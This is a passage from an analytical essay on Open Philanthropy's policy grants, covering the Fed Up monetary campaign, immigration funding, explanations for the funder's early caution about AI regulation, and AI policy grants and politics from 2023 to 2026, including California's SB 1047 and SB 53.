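However, the Fed had its own reasons to change. According to Reg Report's *Fed revises monetary policy framework to focus on inflation 'over time'* (2020), Powell explained the change by saying that if people come to expect inflation below 2 per cent, interest rates fall too, leaving the Fed less room to cut them in a recession. Officials could have reached that conclusion from years of low inflation without any campaign.

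Berger said in 2021 that the grantees "might've played a small role" in the government's greater focus on employment, and called this "a big win". The public evidence supports little more than the possibility of a small role. Staff had planned to look for signs of influence in the transcripts of the Fed's meetings, but the Fed publishes these only after about five years. The transcripts for 2020 were not due until 2026, well after the US grants had ended. The next recession was also supposed to show whether the campaign worked, but it came with a pandemic, and officials might have responded forcefully even without the campaign.

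### Did the advocates push the wrong way?

US inflation then rose quickly, reaching 7.9 per cent by early 2022, according to *Critique of OpenPhil's macroeconomic policy advocacy*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that blamed Open Philanthropy for part of the increase. The post accepts that the programme as a whole may have done good and focuses on the grants from 2021. It argues that the first trillion dollars of government stimulus produced a strong recovery, while the last half trillion added a lot of inflation and few jobs.

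The evidence that policy was too loose in 2021 is fairly strong. That November, most economists in one survey agreed that the combination of government spending and low interest rates risked prolonged high inflation. It is harder to say whether staff should have known this when they made the grants. In June, most economists in the same survey had been uncertain about the same question. In May, private forecasters had put the chance of inflation above 4 per cent that year at only 0.5 per cent, although one academic paper estimated a 32 per cent chance that it would exceed 6 per cent in 2022.

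The criticism's weakest claim is that the grantees made policy looser, for which the post offers little evidence beyond Berger's own remark. The post also argues that the advocacy was not a big win because it either caused harmful inflation or had no effect. But the same advocacy could have helped in 2020, when unemployment was high, and done harm a year later.

The staff member who oversaw the grants replied that any approach will sometimes produce too much inflation and sometimes too much unemployment. A funder that pushes for less unemployment in recessions must accept a greater risk of inflation in booms. This is a fair defence of the long-term strategy, but it does not show that the 2021 grants were well timed.

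Another commenter questioned how Open Philanthropy had chosen sides. Karnofsky had told the journalist Ezra Klein that it did not try to teach the Fed economics, but funded groups with their own expertise that cared a great deal about full employment. The commenter pointed out that economists who favour higher rates would also say they care about everyone equally, so staff may have mistaken a technical disagreement for a difference in values.

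In August 2025 the Fed undid much of its 2020 framework. It dropped the makeup strategy, which it had designed for a period of very low inflation and interest rates, as Kitco's *Fed's Powell announces policy framework tweaks for changed economic landscape* (2025) reported. It also removed the word "shortfalls", which Employ America had urged it to keep a week earlier, crediting the wording with helping to bring about the rapid recovery from the 2020 recession. But according to Employ America's *2025 framework update reaction* (2025), the new statement still accepts that employment may at times exceed the Fed's estimates of its maximum. The advocates kept part of what they wanted, but the Fed also stressed that it might act early if a tight labour market threatened to push up prices.

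Inflation was probably not the main reason Open Philanthropy stopped funding this work in the United States. *Two tentative concerns*, another post on the forum, quotes Berger saying that staff expected to find better opportunities elsewhere and might end up "declaring victory". He said this in July 2021, when most economists were still unsure about inflation. Employ America received an exit grant of $1.25 million and later found other support, including $800,000 from the Hewlett Foundation in 2024.

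### Immigration research without a constituency

The immigration programme relied more on research. One of its main grantees was Michael Clemens, who led a team at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington. His work had helped persuade staff to consider immigration. They began funding his team in 2014 and in 2017 increased their support from about $400,000 to $600,000 a year.

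Open Philanthropy staff guessed that the team's work had not yet caused any significant policy change, which did not surprise them after only three years. They were more troubled that Clemens's proposals had very little political or public support and that nobody had a plan to build it. They gave the new grant roughly a 50 per cent chance of success by their own undemanding tests. An extremely well-received book by Clemens would count, as would plans ambitious enough to persuade Open Philanthropy to give more.

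In March 2020 staff renewed the grant, at the old rate for one year and at $200,000 a year after that. They later gave $450,000 over three years for Clemens's research at George Mason University.

Clemens's clearest practical success was his team's support for the seasonal farm work project for Haitians that Open Philanthropy funded. That success was fragile because the project depended on visas, and in January 2018 the US government removed Haiti from the list of countries whose citizens could get them.

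### Waiting for an opening in Congress

Open Philanthropy also paid for work closer to Congress. In 2015 it gave $360,000 to the Niskanen Center, a new libertarian think tank that wanted to admit more immigrants, including people without advanced skills. The centre planned to draft legislation and brief members of Congress. Its proposals included more temporary work visas and a larger role for states in deciding how many immigrants to accept.

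Staff hoped these ideas would be included in a large immigration bill that experts expected Congress to consider in 2017. Donald Trump's election in 2016 made such a bill much less likely. Staff still renewed the grant in January 2018, with $400,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy wrote that it did not expect "significant positive movement on immigration at the federal level" for the next few years. The renewal paid for the centre to develop policy ideas and relationships that might be useful later.

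In January 2020 Open Philanthropy gave the centre a $200,000 exit grant to cover one more year, which would have run out at about the time Joe Biden replaced Trump. A funder that pays a group to be ready for a political opportunity needs to keep funding it until the opportunity comes, and Open Philanthropy withdrew just as the politics were about to change.

In March 2019, Open Philanthropy helped launch Labor Mobility Partnerships, which promotes ways for people to work abroad legally. Open Philanthropy made an exit grant to the group in 2020. Open Borders' *Understanding Open Philanthropy's work on migration policy* reports that the funder had never intended to support the group for long, so the exit is weak evidence of a retreat from immigration.

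Open Borders, a website advocating freer migration, published this analysis in 2021. Its author concluded that Open Philanthropy's staff still thought immigration was important and neglected but had lost confidence that their grants could change policy. The rising bar for US grants made the problem worse. The author believed that other donors seeking the greatest measurable benefit should also become more pessimistic about the cause.

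This interpretation fits the grant pages, although Open Philanthropy told the author that it was not ready to discuss its plans. But the programme was a limited test of what money could achieve, because it was small and split its grants among research, refugees, migration programmes and advocacy. Staff found fewer foundations in refugee work than they had expected, and that work kept its funding of about $500,000 a year while other grants shrank.

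Congress passed no major immigration reform while Open Philanthropy was funding the cause, and Trump moved policy further from the funder's aims after he returned to office. In January 2025 he suspended refugee admissions, and that September he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas. These setbacks are weak evidence of the quality of the grantees' work, since no think tank of their size could have decided two presidential elections.

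### Was AI too early or too uncertain?

Open Philanthropy funded advocacy even when its short-term prospects were poor, as the Niskanen grant shows. In AI, staff also funded preparation for later opportunities, through CSET and the Technology Policy Fellowship. But Niskanen had proposals ready for a sympathetic Congress, while the AI grantees were still working out what to propose. The chance of winning was low in all these causes, so if AI advocacy was premature, it was because staff did not know what to ask for.

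Fed Up is harder to reconcile with the argument that AI policy was too uncertain, because staff funded the campaign for years while doubting its main demand. Their doubts were about interest rates at a particular moment, though. They believed that the Fed gave too little weight to unemployment over the long run, while Muehlhauser had no such settled view about AI.

Mistakes in monetary policy also seemed easier to contain. In 2014 staff saw no chance that Fed Up would push policy beyond the range that Fed officials were already considering. The Fed also rewrote its 2020 framework after only five years. Even so, the inflation of 2021 and 2022 did harm that later rate increases could not undo.

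In an interview with Wiblin (2021), *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Berger said another reason to prefer causes such as US policy is that a funder can see whether its work is succeeding and change course. That was true of prison numbers, but much less so of Fed Up. Staff predicted in 2015 that they would probably never find out whether the campaign had influenced interest rates. The difficulty of measuring results therefore cannot explain why they funded Fed Up but no similar campaign on AI.

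Fed Up also suggests a kind of AI advocacy that staff could have tried. Staff were more comfortable with its call for openness in choosing Fed officials than with its views on interest rates, because openness seemed likely to help regardless of which policy was right. An early campaign to make AI companies report accidents or disclose their safety tests might have had the same advantage, since it would not have required anyone to know whether AI progress should speed up or slow down. It would still have carried some risk of annoying AI researchers.

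## How participants and critics explained the caution

Effective altruists were already arguing about politics when Open Philanthropy began its AI grants in 2015. People inside and outside the movement have since explained Open Philanthropy's caution about AI policy in several ways. Accounts written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 deserve more weight than later ones, because by the spring of 2023 governments had clearly become interested in AI, and it was easy to forget how unlikely that had once seemed.

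### Before ChatGPT

In 2015 critics often complained that effective altruists gave to charities while leaving unjust laws and institutions alone. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, the career advice charity, replied that July in *Effective altruists love systemic change*. He pointed to Open Philanthropy's work on immigration, criminal justice and macroeconomic policy. He also favoured some reforms that would expand the role of government, including a price on greenhouse gas emissions and stricter rules for banks, and noted that organisations working on threats to human survival were very interested in the regulation of new technologies. At least one prominent effective altruist was therefore comfortable with new rules in the same year that Open Philanthropy's staff called AI regulation premature.

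The blogger Scott Alexander was more worried about politics. In Slate Star Codex's *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), he separated causes that almost nobody opposes, such as healing the sick, from causes such as the minimum wage, where the main obstacle is other people. He argued that if effective altruists gave $10 million to each US party, the donations would cancel out, and if they all backed the same side, it might be the wrong one. His example was Friedrich Engels, who took a job he disliked to support Karl Marx. Alexander also feared that political campaigns would put off recruits who disagreed with them. After reading the comments, he was no longer sure of the argument about backing the wrong side, but he still thought losing recruits was a real drawback.

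Alexander counted AI risk among the uncontroversial causes because people who found it silly were happy to let others work on it. He considered open borders one of the riskier political causes. A funder who followed his reasoning would pay for AI safety research but avoid campaigning for AI regulation, which could make an uncontroversial cause disputed. But such a funder would also have avoided prosecutors' elections and zoning fights. Alexander had no role at Open Philanthropy, and its US grants show that it did not share his general reluctance.

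Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours was urging people to go into AI policy. It published Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. Wiblin (2017) presented the guide in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, alongside questions such as whether an arms race would require an international treaty. In another early guide, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, the charity called policy work as important as technical work and more neglected, even though it estimated that only 20 to 50 people worked full-time on technical AI safety.

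80,000 Hours had hired a specialist in AI policy careers by 2019. *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* argued that governments could encourage or prevent a race in which developers neglected safety, and that more people in government should understand AI. 80,000 Hours wanted people in place before the important decisions were made, as Open Philanthropy later did with its fellowship. Their agreement is weak corroboration, because Open Philanthropy had funded 80,000 Hours partly for its effect on AI governance.

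In August 2022 Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. The question he heard most often about AI safety was why people who feared AI did not treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. He answered that AI companies and people worried about AI were allies. People worried about AI had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. He argued that a hostile campaign would put this cooperation at risk and might turn AI researchers in general against safety work.

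Alexander also thought shaming would work best on the companies that cared most, which would hand the lead to others. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048 (he invented the dates). He considered regulation, including rules that would let only three large companies do advanced research, and said he would accept such rules if necessary. But when he asked AI policy specialists what their plan was, they said that somebody else was probably working on it or that it might be secret.

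### Would slowing down have helped a rival?

Four months later, Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down without much thought. She listed the usual objections, including regulators' ignorance, and some motives people were less likely to defend, such as disliking conflict with friends at AI companies or hoping to live long enough to enjoy what AI might bring.

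Grace quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected attempts at regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. She doubted this, because the median researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. She also thought societies often held back valuable technologies. US regulators had banned human trials of vaccines against strep A for decades, though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

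Grace examined the worry about China with a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. If either builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which both lose 10 units. If there is no catastrophe, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other. A player who builds alone therefore expects ½ × (10 − 1) + ½ × (−10 − 1) = −1. The table shows one player's expected result in each case.

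| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. The result changes with the probability of catastrophe, *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so building against a cautious rival is the better choice only if *p* is below 45 per cent. If the rival is building, joining in is better until *p* reaches 90 per cent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the 45 per cent threshold falls to about 8 per cent, within the range that AI researchers gave, but the 90 per cent threshold does not change.

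These payoffs are made up, and Grace used the game only to show that the case for racing is not obvious. The game also helps explain why thoughtful people disagreed about regulation. A law that slows one country can be harmful if its rivals carry on, but very useful if they slow down too. Muehlhauser had raised the same doubt in 2020. However, the game gives a funder a reason to work on international agreements, and Grace thought people were too quick to assume such agreements were impossible.

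Karnofsky remained cautious three months after ChatGPT's release. In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (Karnofsky 2023), published on 24 February, he wrote that he was nervous about most ways governments might get involved in AI at that point. He thought governments found it harder than companies to drop rules that had stopped making sense, and he feared they would care more about beating other countries than about dangers to everyone. He wanted them to hire people who understood the risks, follow AI progress abroad, pay for safety research and keep the option of regulating later. He wrote this before he could know how quickly political opinion would move, so it is good evidence that his earlier caution was sincere.

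### Explanations after the fact

Later in 2023, a long-time reader of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* why the field had no plan for persuading the public when the opportunity came. One commenter replied that the field had been tiny, that nobody had known which policies to ask for or which arguments they would have to answer, and that any plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. Another blamed a subculture with many thinkers and few organisers, some of whose members had discouraged attempts to reach a wide audience.

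A researcher at an AI company had expected public concern to grow slowly, which would let the field ask for a little more each year. He would have wanted some "huge asks" ready if he had foreseen how suddenly things would change. Expecting slow change is a different mistake from opposing regulation, but it would have led to much the same grants.

Other commenters rejected the question. One thought public communication had gone well, since newspapers were sympathetic and the British government was spending millions on AI safety. He or she credited 20 years of groundwork. Another pointed out that the field could have prepared for many futures that never happened. The person who asked the question accepted that the answer was obvious only in hindsight. But at least one participant had acted in time, moving from technical research to public outreach during 2022, partly because wealthy and well-connected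 people he met were becoming anxious about AI.

Participants in the thread also raised the possibility that many early thinkers had expected AI to advance from modest to overwhelming abilities too fast for governments to react, in which case only technical preparation would matter. This does not fit Open Philanthropy well. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the older research institutes expected a sudden leap, while the newer group around Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano expected more gradual progress, which would leave time to learn how to govern AI.

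In Open Philanthropy's 2025 retrospective, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that there had been few obvious ways to improve the outcome when the funder began. They quoted Muehlhauser's 2020 doubts about whether regulation would reduce the risks or increase them. "Given this uncertainty", they wrote, the funder had paid for academic research, new institutions and training. It also left grantees free to disagree with it and with one another, which Berger and Oehlsen considered a strength.

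Berger and Oehlsen's account matches what Muehlhauser wrote at the time, but it is selective. They use a statement from 2020 to explain choices that began in 2015. They leave out Karnofsky's fear that talk of regulation would antagonise AI researchers, and their history of the early years omits the $30 million grant to OpenAI. Their essay was also part of a series encouraging other donors to fund AI safety, so they had a reason to present the early caution as open-mindedness.

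Faulty memory and later editing can both make retrospective accounts unreliable. 80,000 Hours revised its 2019 advice on government careers, *Working in US AI policy*, in July 2023, so the current online text is a poor guide to what the charity thought four years earlier. Open Philanthropy said in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* that it had no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff often disagreed, so no single person can speak for the funder.

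Private advice leaves even less of a record. The researcher who wished for "huge asks" had spent his time in detailed conversations with people making important decisions, and warned that little evidence of this would ever be public. Muehlhauser also referred to unpublished work on policy goals. Some effective altruists may therefore have pressed officials for particular AI rules before 2023 without writing about it. People who do this have good reasons to keep quiet. Most of the surviving testimony comes from essays by bloggers and researchers, who did not recommend grants.

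### Seven rival explanations

The table sets out the main explanations, with a prediction that follows from each and a fact that is hard to reconcile with it.

| Explanation | Who offers it | What it predicts | Fact against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew which policies would help | Muehlhauser; Berger and Oehlsen | Research first, and advocacy once a goal looks clearly good | Staff funded Fed Up for years while doubting its main demand |
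| Dangerous AI was too far off | Open Philanthropy's staff in 2015 | Caution fades as the technology gets closer | Karnofsky was still nervous about regulation after ChatGPT |
| Campaigns would politicise AI or alienate researchers | Karnofsky in 2016; Alexander; Byrnes | Quiet advice, but no public campaigns | Many AI researchers took the risk seriously themselves |
| Governments would regulate badly | Karnofsky in 2023 | Little effort to involve governments | CSET received $55 million to advise them |
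| There were too few suitable grantees | Muehlhauser; a commenter on LessWrong | Spending rises as capable groups appear | In housing, the funder helped to build a movement that had almost no organisers |
| Different teams had different habits | The organisation's structure suggests it | Caution follows the person in charge | Karnofsky helped to choose the US causes and also wrote the case for caution on AI |
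| The funder was too close to AI companies | Campos and Schiff stress the ties; Alexander defends them | Reluctance to support rules the companies dislike | Staff called regulation premature two years before the OpenAI grant |

None of these facts disproves an explanation completely, since several causes can work together. Some of the explanations would also have led to nearly the same grants. In 2016 a funder would have avoided AI campaigns whether it thought the technology was distant or did not know what to ask for. In early 2023, however, AI was advancing quickly and Karnofsky still hesitated. He gave the same reason as before, that people knew very little about what the important situations would look like. Uncertainty about policy therefore explains the caution better than a belief that AI was distant.

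That uncertainty partly caused the shortage of grantees. With a clear goal, Muehlhauser could have funded capable outsiders, as his colleagues did in housing. A shortage of people alone would have limited the number of grants, but it would not have made staff prefer research to campaigns.

The division into separate teams probably mattered less than the organisation's structure suggests. Karnofsky published the reasoning behind both the US policy causes and the early AI work, often only a year or two apart. Berger, who had been the main figure in the US advocacy grants, later co-wrote the funder's history of its AI work. In it he defended the early approach and did not say that his colleagues should have campaigned sooner. He may have been loyal to them, but he gave no sign of a hidden disagreement between a political side of the organisation and a cautious one.

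The charge that Open Philanthropy was close to the companies is harder to settle, because the OpenAI grant came after the caution began but the relationships were older. Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy in 2015. Campos and Schiff report that he and Christiano attended the dinner where OpenAI began, and that each later led its safety team. Amodei then founded Anthropic, which raised $580 million in an early round. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of that money came from effective altruists and rationalists, a related community, who were convinced by Anthropic's promises about safety.

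Critics of the OpenAI grant say that it sped up dangerous research. Campos and Schiff cite Moskovitz's reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, so the grant gained some influence over safety while doing little added harm. In the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI safety research, some participants go further and fault the whole strategy of working with AI developers. One reply is that capabilities may have been easier to advance than safety, in which case it is unclear that there was a better strategy.

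This argument addresses whether the alliance was wise, not whether it caused the caution about regulation. A funder would have avoided attacking AI companies whether it wanted to protect its friends' businesses or to keep the researchers who worked there interested in safety. Support for a rule that the companies opposed would help distinguish these motives, but the grant records from before 2023 contain no clear case. By 2025, Berger and Oehlsen listed proposals to make large AI developers adopt safety practices, including SB 53 in California, among the work they valued. That weakens the idea that the ties ruled out supporting regulation altogether.

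### Asking government to do less

Campaigners for housing, immigration and prison reform mostly wanted governments to restrict people less, by allowing more building, admitting more migrants and locking up fewer people, while AI safety advocates wanted governments to oversee companies that had been free to do as they liked. Perhaps Open Philanthropy, or the community around it, was more comfortable with removing rules than with adding them.

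There are traces of such an attitude. Alexander called himself a "sort-of-libertarian" who hated the regulations he was prepared to accept. *What AI companies can do today to help* (Karnofsky 2023) gave advice to AI developers. A reader, Sam Ward, agreed with nearly all of it but thought governments should be encouraged to pay more attention to AI. Ward thought technology people had learned to play down government while resisting rules that would stifle harmless products, and that this habit was "maladaptive" for AI as powerful as people feared.

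But the grants do not follow this pattern closely. In macroeconomic policy, Open Philanthropy paid for a campaign to keep interest rates low and for research on government spending that would start automatically in a recession. Neither removes a restriction, and the second gives government a larger role. In Seattle, it supported a plan that required developers to include some cheaper homes. In California, it wanted the state to take power from cities, and later paid for lawsuits against cities that broke state law. By the end of 2021, it had hired someone to run a programme on air pollution in South Asia, a problem that governments usually tackle with stricter rules.

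The explanation holds up better in a more modest form, in which the difference between removing rules and adding them matters mainly because it affects how clearly a campaigner can say what should change. Campaigners who oppose an existing restriction can read it, measure some of its effects and ask a legislature to relax it. Those who want a new system of oversight have to decide whom it covers, what those covered must do and who will check. In 2016 nobody could say which AI systems would be dangerous, so every one of these choices would have been a guess.

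American zoning rules illustrate Karnofsky's worry about rules that outlast their purpose, because they have proved very hard to remove. A funder that had spent years fighting them might reasonably hesitate to help create new rules for a technology it did not understand. But good rules would be just as hard to remove, so the worry counts against early regulation only if the first rules are likely to be bad.

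### Biosecurity and farm animals

Open Philanthropy cannot have objected to regulation in general, because before 2023 it made policy grants in biosecurity and farm animal welfare, where people often want more rules. In biosecurity, which aims to prevent pandemics and biological attacks, they want closer supervision of dangerous research and better preparation by governments. Animal welfare campaigners want limits on how farmers may confine animals.

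The biosecurity grants are the closer comparison, since Karnofsky oversaw both biosecurity and AI, and both dealt with rare catastrophes. Recipients included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which does research and advises officials, and a panel of former officials that recommended reforms to US biodefence. These grants resemble the funding for CSET more than that for California YIMBY. They suggest that Open Philanthropy generally preferred expert advice to public campaigns in its work on catastrophic risks, not just those from AI.

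Biosecurity experts had more to recommend than AI policy experts did. Pandemics had happened before, public health agencies already existed, and specialists had long debated how to regulate work on dangerous germs. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that people who cared about the long-term future had found it harder to agree on strategy in AI governance than in biosecurity. The comparison supports the view that uncertainty about goals held AI policy back, though he was judging his own field and published no measure of agreement in either.

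Farm animal welfare contrasts more sharply with AI policy, because Open Philanthropy funded confrontational campaigns there. Its grantees included the Humane League, which pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. In 2015, Wiblin noted that effective altruists were also working on, or giving to, lobbying for stricter animal welfare regulation. Opponents were well organised and a new rule could raise food prices, but Open Philanthropy's staff did not conclude that they should spend years on research before backing a campaign.

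Two differences could account for this. Few people who care about hens doubt that they are better off outside cages, whereas experts could not agree even on whether slower AI progress would be safer. Success is also easier to measure for hens, because campaigners can count how many have been let out. Campos and Schiff similarly contrast environmental campaigns, which can measure water quality or carbon emissions, with efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe, whose funders must rely on indirect signs of success.

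The other difference is that animal welfare campaigners could make enemies of egg producers without hurting their cause, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted AI researchers to help make AI safe. The two causes differ in both respects, so one cannot tell from the comparison whether the funder held back because it did not know what to ask for or because it did not want to lose the researchers' help.

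## What happened when AI policy was funded more freely, 2023 to 2026

In spring 2023 Luke Muehlhauser named AI policies he tentatively favoured, and Open Philanthropy soon began to pay groups to promote AI policy. Staff had worried that this kind of work could lead to clumsy laws, party conflict or a backlash from AI researchers. The years that followed are weak evidence of whether they were right, because ChatGPT's release changed the technology, public opinion and politics at about the same time as the grants changed. A law passed in 2025 may have had nothing to do with a grant made in 2023, and a campaign that did no damage in 2025 might still have backfired in 2016.

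### Twelve tentative ideas

In April 2023 Muehlhauser published 12 ideas for US policy that he thought would probably reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. In 2020 he had been unable to offer a concrete list of goals. The new ideas fall into four groups:

- **AI models:** require a licence to develop the most capable models, control their export, protect them against theft and have independent auditors help test them.
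- **Chips:** build security features into advanced chips, track who owns them, license large clusters and make it possible to shut a cluster down quickly.
- **Research:** pay for certain kinds of safety research and for better defences against hackers.
- **Legal rules:** make developers report certain accidents, clarify when they are liable for harm and let them cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

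Muehlhauser thought the United States generally regulated too much, but made an exception for AI, which many experts believed might cause human extinction. He stressed that the opinions were his own and disclosed that he sat on the board of the AI developer Anthropic, without pay or shares.

He was still unsure whether the ideas would do good or harm. He wrote that none had received enough scrutiny or was detailed enough to put into effect. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research, but he now weakly expected them to do harm because they might bring dangerous AI sooner.

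However, many of the ideas would give governments information or a way to act later, and a funder could support them without deciding whether AI should advance faster or slower. Muehlhauser cared more about being able to slow AI down during the most dangerous period than about slowing it immediately.

Some of these ideas, such as accident reporting, could have been proposed years earlier. Muehlhauser compared it to the system used in aviation, which long predates ChatGPT. This supports the reader who told him in 2021 that setting goals was neglected rather than hard. Licensing would have been harder to propose early, because a regulator has to know which models to license. Muehlhauser suggested a threshold based on the computing power used in training, which made more sense once very large models had proved so capable.

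Karnofsky had worried in 2016 about how people would react to talk of regulation, and the economist Tyler Cowen reacted much as he had feared. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), Cowen said he could accept some of the list's ideas if regulators applied them liberally. But he thought the chip proposal amounted to mass surveillance of computers, would drive activity underground and would "hurt the EA brand". He also asked why Muehlhauser wanted so many new rules but did not propose ending government subsidies for AI.

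### What the new grants paid for

By October 2024 Open Philanthropy was inviting applications for AI governance grants. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists six subjects, including government policy, company policy, law and international governance. None is called advocacy, and for five of them the funder wanted people to develop and vet ideas. But it did not exclude campaigners. Granted AI's *Request for Proposals*, a copy of the notice with its footnotes, shows that 501(c)(4) organisations could apply for general support.

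So many people applied that staff raised the standard in October 2024. They closed the request in January 2026 to spend more time finding and filling gaps in the field.

Some grants from this period openly paid for advocacy. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy* describes a $552,500 grant for research and advocacy on AI safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group focused on AI, received $3 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*. That grant closely resembles the two-year, $2 million grant that California YIMBY received in 2019, and both groups could spend the money as they chose. Kindora also lists Americans for Responsible Innovation among the recipients of the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, the funder's own 501(c)(4).

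Think tanks still received larger sums. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records $11.5 million over two years for a group that studies AI standards, computing power and international governance. That is almost four times the grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

There is little evidence that the funder itself lobbied on AI. Legis1 (2026) found two reports in which the Action Fund disclosed $110,000 each for a lobbying firm's services in the second quarter of 2026. Neither report gives the subject of the lobbying, which may not have been AI, since the funder also works on housing, foreign aid and global health.

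Its job advertisements are more revealing. In autumn 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy* sought people for "U.S. AI policy engagement and advocacy work" and warned that "it isn't a research position". Successful applicants might begin with four goals:

- more openness about what the most advanced AI systems can do
- security standards for those systems
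- tests for risks to national security
- a government better able to foresee and handle such risks.

The funder did not expect these advisers to register as lobbyists. But it now had a short public list of things to ask for, which was milder than Muehlhauser's and did not mention licences or remote shutdown.

### How much the money grew

The funder's total spending on AI rose steeply, though its published figures do not show how much went to policy. In 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that it had given more than $450 million for work on AI risk since it began. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2026 alone. The table compares this spending with its biosecurity grants.

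| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | More than $150 million before the year's end |

AI spending was on course to grow about sixfold in two years, but biosecurity spending had already grown fivefold. So much of the increase in AI spending probably happened because the funder had more money and was in more of a hurry, not because it had changed its opinion of AI policy. The types of grant and the wording of the job advertisements are better evidence that attitudes had changed.

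Coefficient Giving still dominated the field. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that it gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and that the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. Coefficient Giving gave about 70 per cent of the total from the funders listed, although the list may count some grants twice. If its staff undervalued a kind of work, other donors could not easily make up the missing funding.

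### Did regulation come too early?

In October 2023 President Biden issued the first important federal rules on AI, ordering developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Politico reported that staff at the research organisation RAND had helped draft the order, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND's chief executive was Jason Matheny, CSET's first director. A grant for research and advice can thus bring a funder close to the drafting of a rule, even without a campaign. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

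AI legislation in California followed a similar path to housing reform, and state senator Scott Wiener led both efforts. His first two bills for denser housing near transit had failed. In 2024 he introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut their models down and pay for outside audits. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a charity that Open Philanthropy had funded. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that it applied only to the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security.

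Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Muehlhauser's 2023 list had included incident reporting.

Newsom's veto does not seem to have ruined the cause, since a weaker law, SB 53, passed a year later. SB 53 may have passed because he had rejected the stronger version, in which case early pressure for regulation helped. Nobody can tell how much difference the campaign made without knowing how the legislature would have acted in a quieter political climate.

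Early AI rules have so far shown little sign of doing the harm Karnofsky feared in 2016. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. Neither stopped American companies from releasing much more capable models. However, both mainly required companies to disclose information, so they are a poor test of whether licences or bans would drive research abroad. They also don't show that regulation made a catastrophe less likely.

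### Did AI policy become partisan?

Open Philanthropy's support for people in government attracted hostile attention within months of ChatGPT's success. In October 2023 Politico reported on the fellows whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon had grown out of Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship and had received an initial grant of about $3 million from Open Philanthropy. Politico suggested that the fellows might shift attention from the harm AI was already doing to rules that would suit the leading companies. The AI researcher Deborah Raji warned that only a few companies could comply with a licensing system, which would entrench their power.

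Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Although the funder had avoided telling fellows which laws to support, critics still saw the programme as an attempt to influence legislation. Funding training therefore offered less protection from political controversy than staff might have hoped.

Investors attacked the wider movement too. In a June 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed many AI safety experts as people paid to predict disaster. Fortune (2025) reported that his firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman were backing Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The network planned to support friendly candidates from both parties in the 2026 midterms and oppose those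 it thought would hold AI back or help China overtake the United States. Its position was close to that of David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House.

Supporters of regulation raised nearly as much. By the end of June 2026 Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that wants stronger oversight of AI, had collected $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of this. The group is linked to one super PAC for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Its organisers said the other side's spending had helped their fundraising, which suggests that each campaign was helping the other raise money.

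AI policy had become a bitter and expensive political fight, though both sides sought allies in both parties. The fight also divided the industry, with OpenAI's president backing one side and Anthropic the other. Karnofsky had worried in 2016 about turning AI researchers against safety work, and had not foreseen that a leading developer might fund a campaign for regulation. But Anthropic's support makes it easier for opponents to portray safety rules as a way for the company to hold back its competitors, an accusation Sacks made in October 2025.

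### Did researchers turn against safety work?

AI researchers disagreed about SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, two prominent computer scientists, argued against the bill because they thought it would hinder research and the free sharing of AI models. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped create modern AI, supported it.

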